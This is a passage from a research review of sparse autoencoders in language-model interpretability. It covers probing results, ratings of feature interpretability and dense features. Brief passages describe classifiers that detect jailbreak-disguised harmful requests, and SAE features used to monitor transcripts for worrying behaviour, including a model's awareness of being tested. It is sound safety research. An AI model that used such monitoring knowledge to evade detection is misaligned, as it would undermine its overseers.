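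The same project also tested whether newer SAE designs did better than older ones. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels report that any improvement was marginal at best and not statistically significant. Reconstruction error had been falling for years, but this had made little or no difference to performance on this task.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had developed both Gated and JumpReLU SAEs, reached a similar conclusion in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) that the detector had not seen before. A simple linear classifier on the raw activations was nearly perfect. Classifiers that used about 20 SAE features worked on familiar kinds of request but were clearly worse on new ones, and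 training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team gave fundamental SAE research lower priority and advised others to spend much less effort on improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction.

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that these experiments do not test the main claims about SAEs. He argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into understandable concepts might not produce better classifiers than ordinary methods. For example, the task might depend on many concepts, or on a mixture that the model does not represent as a concept. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the size of the gap still suggested that the SAEs had missed the right concepts, and that the team had changed its mind because of many disappointing results, not just this one.

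If Marks is right that a perfect SAE could fail this test, then the test is a poor way to rank SAEs, and the lack of progress from older to newer designs is also hard to interpret. But his argument doesn't help anyone who hoped to use SAEs for classification, and it leaves open which practical test a better SAE should pass.

Tracing how a model produces an answer is a more natural use of SAEs, but they have strong competition there too. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that make verbs agree with their subjects. Using an improved method for finding the important parts, they found that about 200 neurons accounted for almost all of the behaviour, and that neurons gave explanations as compact as SAE features did. Individual neurons may therefore be more useful for this purpose than the early work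 on SAEs assumed.

SAEs have done better as tools for exploration. The DeepMind team found that SAEs quickly revealed misleading patterns in its data, such as differences in formatting between harmful and harmless requests. Kantamneni and Engels could get similar results without SAEs but found the work considerably easier with them.

Anthropic uses SAEs in much the same way, and its June 2026 *Circuits Updates* calls them "a valuable tool for characterizing important safety behaviors in our models". Its researchers typically start from a transcript in which a model behaves worryingly, look for important active features, and use these to monitor other transcripts or trace the behaviour's causes. The features may indicate, for example, that the model is distressed or aware that someone is testing it.

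The update describes two practical problems, neither about reconstruction error. Even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, and many of the features concern syntax or particular words, which don't matter for safety. Researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program therefore trained an SAE on the average activation over a whole conversation turn. Claude Sonnet 4.6, as judge, preferred the turn-level features as a description of the turn 77% of the time. They were less useful for picking out one turn from ten, with 74% accuracy compared with 95% for ordinary features, which often contain specific words from the text.

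## Whether the findings on feature quality held up

Cunningham and Conerly found TopK and Gated features about equally interpretable, although TopK SAEs had more dense features, which tended to be hard to interpret. Later studies mostly support both findings, but they also give reasons to doubt how much interpretability ratings can show and whether dense features are a defect.

### Later ratings of features

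Rajamanoharan and colleagues ran a blinded study of Gated, TopK and JumpReLU features from 81 SAEs. For each design, layer and part of the layer, they chose the SAEs whose L0 was closest to 20, 75 and 150. Five people each rated one feature from every SAE, which gave 405 ratings. The raters saw examples from a feature's whole range of activations and answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether it mostly had a single meaning. The three designs received similar answers.

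Each design received only 135 ratings. If about half of those ratings were "Yes", the margin of error on the difference between two designs would be about 12 percentage points, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

The same team's automated study was much larger, with 1,000 features from each of 154 SAEs. Gemini Flash, a Google language model, read passages marked with a feature's activations and wrote an explanation of the feature. It then used the explanation to predict the activations on the same passages with the values hidden. The average correlation between predicted and real activations was slightly higher for JumpReLU than for Gated, but this difference was small compared with the variation among features of the same design. Features from an SAE with random weights scored much worse, but still above zero. Because Gemini predicted activations on the same passages it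 had used to write the explanation, a good score doesn't show that the explanation works on new text.

Neither study included a standard SAE, but He and colleagues compared TopK SAEs with standard ones on Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o scored 128 random features from each type of SAE at each of three layers, using the rubric adapted from the note. The scores did not differ significantly between the two types. The TopK SAEs had about 50 active features per token, compared with around 150 for the standard ones, and reconstructed activations at least as well, so the extra sparsity did not visibly reduce interpretability. The two types had also learned similar directions, which makes their similar scores less surprising.

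When the researchers checked some of the features by hand, they agreed with GPT-4o that about 10% had no discernible pattern. They did not try to separate scores of 2 to 5, because they found them hard to tell apart. The rubric can therefore identify features with no discernible pattern but is a weak tool for ranking the rest.

### What the ratings miss

Anthropic's August 2024 *Circuits Updates* introduced two tests that require more than finding a theme in the examples that activate a feature most strongly. In the contrastive test, Claude writes two sentences that are as similar as possible, except that only one involves a chosen concept, such as photosynthesis or sarcasm. The researchers find a feature that is active on just one of the sentences, and Claude predicts which one from other examples that activate the feature. The team designed this test because features often did not follow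 their apparent rule. A "flower" feature, for instance, might be active on a description of one flower but not another.

In the sort test, Claude sees the strongest examples for two features and decides which feature another example is more likely to activate. This is difficult if an SAE has several features with nearly the same meaning.

The team used these tests to compare six SAE variants trained on a medium-sized model. The newer designs had a better trade-off between reconstruction error and test scores than the standard SAE, but scored similarly to each other. This similarity is consistent with the note's finding on TopK and Gated SAEs, but it is weak evidence that the designs are equally good, because the team thought its tests were probably too coarse to tell them apart.

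The standard SAE's lower scores seem to conflict with the Llama result. This may be because the contrastive test includes weak activations, which the rubric leaves out, and one version of the test weights weak and strong activations equally.

Anthropic cautioned that the tests measure only "a single notion" of interpretability. The tests are also not fully independent of the SAE's loss. The team had chosen which metrics to trust partly by checking that they improved as the loss fell, because its earlier experiments suggested that a lower loss meant better features. The later work on artificial data and frozen baselines gives reasons to doubt that this is always true.

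*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) points out two further problems with interpretability ratings. A feature with five unrelated meanings can get a high score if its explanation lists all five. Averaging scores over randomly chosen features also gives equal weight to features that rarely matter and features that supply much of the SAE's activation on many tokens.

Their survey covers more than 600 SAEs and over 28,000 sampled features. A language model wrote a short explanation of each feature and used it to rank three passages by how strongly they activated the feature. Guessing would give the right order one time in six. The researchers also sorted features by dominance, the average share of an SAE's total activation that a feature supplies. The model ranked the passages correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest. The gap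 varied by design:

| Design | Correct rankings, most dominant quarter | Correct rankings, other features | Median L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 59.2% | 64.3% | 100 |
| BatchTopK | 61.5% | 67.4% | 49 |
| Standard | 60.5% | 61.6% | 354 |
| JumpReLU | 58.7% | 57.6% | 682 |
| Gated | 60.8% | 59.1% | 1,383 |

The most dominant features did significantly worse in TopK, BatchTopK and standard SAEs, but not in JumpReLU or Gated ones. This resembles the note's finding that TopK SAEs have a group of heavily used features that are harder to interpret than the rest. However, the Gated SAEs were barely sparse, typically with more active features per token than the activations had dimensions, so no single feature could supply much of the total.

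Zhang and Wang avoided this problem on artificial data, where they controlled sparsity during training. The most dominant features there were significantly worse in all 15 JumpReLU SAEs but in only 3 of 15 Gated ones, the fewest of any design. Gated SAEs may therefore have a real advantage. However, dominance differs from density, and the gap in real models remained when the researchers compared features that were active equally often.

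### How common dense features are

Rajamanoharan and colleagues counted dense features on about 10 million tokens and got the same result as the note. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs consistently had more features active on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs, and TopK had at least as many as JumpReLU. Even the least sparse SAEs had fewer than 80 such features out of about 131,000 (under 0.06%), and the sparsest had almost none.

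Gated SAEs have fewer very dense features than JumpReLU SAEs, but this result depends on the frequency threshold. When the team counted features active on over 1% of tokens, Gated SAEs had about as many as JumpReLU SAEs, and considerably more when L0 was higher.

In Anthropic's earlier experiments, the tanh penalty had produced many uninterpretable dense features. By August 2024, SAEs trained with tanh had about as many dense features as other variants, with roughly the same interpretability. The team's best guess was that its April changes to training had fixed the problem, but it did not test which change was responsible. A difference between two designs in one lab's SAEs may therefore not appear in another's if the two labs train differently.

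Zhang and Wang found a far more extreme case. In one JumpReLU SAE trained on a Pythia model, 10.18% of features were active more than 90% of the time, compared with 0.02–0.04% in a typical SAE in the survey.

The extreme case is consistent with the earlier counts because it comes from an SAE that was hardly sparse. If 10.18% of features are each active on over 90% of tokens, then more than 9% of the dictionary is active on an average token. Even in the survey's smallest dictionaries, of 4,096 features, that is at least 375 features per token. In the DeepMind comparison, L0 was below 100, so at most 111 features could each be active on over 90% of tokens, which is less than 0.1% of the 131,000 features.

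Another of the survey's results seems to reverse the note's finding. For each SAE, Zhang and Wang recorded how often its most active feature was active. The median was 0.597 for TopK and 0.749 for BatchTopK, but between 0.990 and 0.999 for standard, p-annealing, Gated and JumpReLU SAEs. By this measure, TopK has the least extreme features and Gated has some of the most extreme.

But this measures how dense the most active feature is, whereas the earlier studies counted dense features. Suppose a Gated SAE has one feature active on 99% of tokens and no others above 10%, while a TopK SAE has 50 features active on 10% to 60% of tokens. The TopK SAE has 50 times as many dense features, but the Gated SAE has the densest one. The survey's Gated and JumpReLU SAEs also had much higher L0s than its TopK SAEs, so they could have more features that are almost always active.

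### Whether dense features are a fault

Many researchers treated dense features as a sign that training had gone wrong. Anthropic's team wrote in April 2025 that it had often assumed they were "uninterpretable noise or background activation". Zhengfu He and colleagues expected features to be uninterpretable if too many were active frequently, and aimed for fewer than 2% of features to be active on more than 10% of tokens. (An SAE with 32,768 features and K at 50 always meets this target, because at most 500 of its features, or 1.5%, can be active that often.) Some DeepMind researchers tried to remove dense features from JumpReLU SAEs by adding a penalty to the loss.

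Sun and colleagues tested whether dense features come from the training procedure or from the language model. They trained a TopK SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the model's last layer, and identified the directions of its dense features. They then removed everything along those directions from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of non-dense features, dense features still appeared. Training for longer didn't reduce the number of dense features.

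This is good evidence that dense features reflect a signal in the activations. It doesn't show that the language model uses that signal, since an SAE would also need dense features to reconstruct a strong signal that later computation ignored. To show that the model uses it, the researchers needed to change the signal and see how the model's output changed.

One such experiment involved directions that have almost no direct effect on which token the model predicts next. They can still affect the model's confidence, because the model rescales the whole activation vector to a standard length before predicting. For example, if the useful part of the vector has length 3 and a perpendicular, unused part has length 4, the whole vector has length 5, so rescaling it to length 1 shrinks the useful part to 0.6. Without the unused part, the useful part would have length 1 after rescaling, and the prediction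 would be more confident.

Sun and colleagues found a pair of dense features that appears to work this way. Removing the pair's signal made the model more confident, and this effect was much smaller when they held the rescaling fixed. Features aligned with these mostly ignored directions made up 40% of the dense features at that layer, although removing some of them had little effect on confidence.

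Another 20% made the next token more or less likely to start with a particular letter. One of these was active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affected most began with R. A rater who looks only at the text that activates such a feature may see no pattern, because the pattern is in how the feature affects the next token.

Other dense features seem to change their meaning from one text to the next. One pair in a middle layer seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues took several such pairs, strengthened one feature or the other, and let the model continue the text. A language model then judged which feature's examples the continuation resembled. It rated 2–5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 53–80% when they came from other texts. The features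 may track whichever topic is active, though the researchers could not rule out a fixed but very abstract meaning.

Dense features also tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions. This makes sense for a quantity that can be positive or negative, because an SAE's activations can't go below zero, so it needs one feature for each sign. A single signal that is always present can therefore count as two dense features.

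Anthropic's April 2025 update supports a similar view with a simpler method. The team inspected the ten densest features of a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts the outputs of a model's MLP layers instead of reconstructing its own input. They found plausible meanings for six, many related to punctuation or grammar, such as commas, newlines and places where a sentence could end. The transcoder had 30 million features, enough to split a broad feature into many narrow ones, so the team suspected there was a reason all ten had not been split. But they did not test what any of the ten did, and they found no opposite pairs. Results from a transcoder also may not apply to SAEs.

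The update also describes an earlier comparison of SAEs from several training runs. Together, each SAE's dense features covered the same subspace, but the individual features often pointed in different directions. Each dense feature may therefore be an arbitrary mixture of signals that the model uses. In that case, raters would be right that the feature has no clear meaning, but removing it would still lose information the model uses.

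The evidence is far from complete. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense features they studied, and they suspect some are noisy mixtures of sparse ones. They ran the retraining test only on the last layer, where dense features are more numerous than in the middle layers and often serve different purposes.

Some evidence suggests that an SAE can have more dense features without becoming less useful. In *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*, Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025) changed BatchTopK so that only features with high overall activity in a batch can be selected. Compared with ordinary BatchTopK, some versions had two to three times as many features active on over 10% of tokens. These versions were better at detecting known concepts and had less feature absorption, with a modest increase in reconstruction error. But the change also excludes rare features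 with high activations, so the extra dense features may not be the reason for the improvements. The researchers tested the method on only one small language model, and on artificial data it reconstructed activations much worse than BatchTopK.
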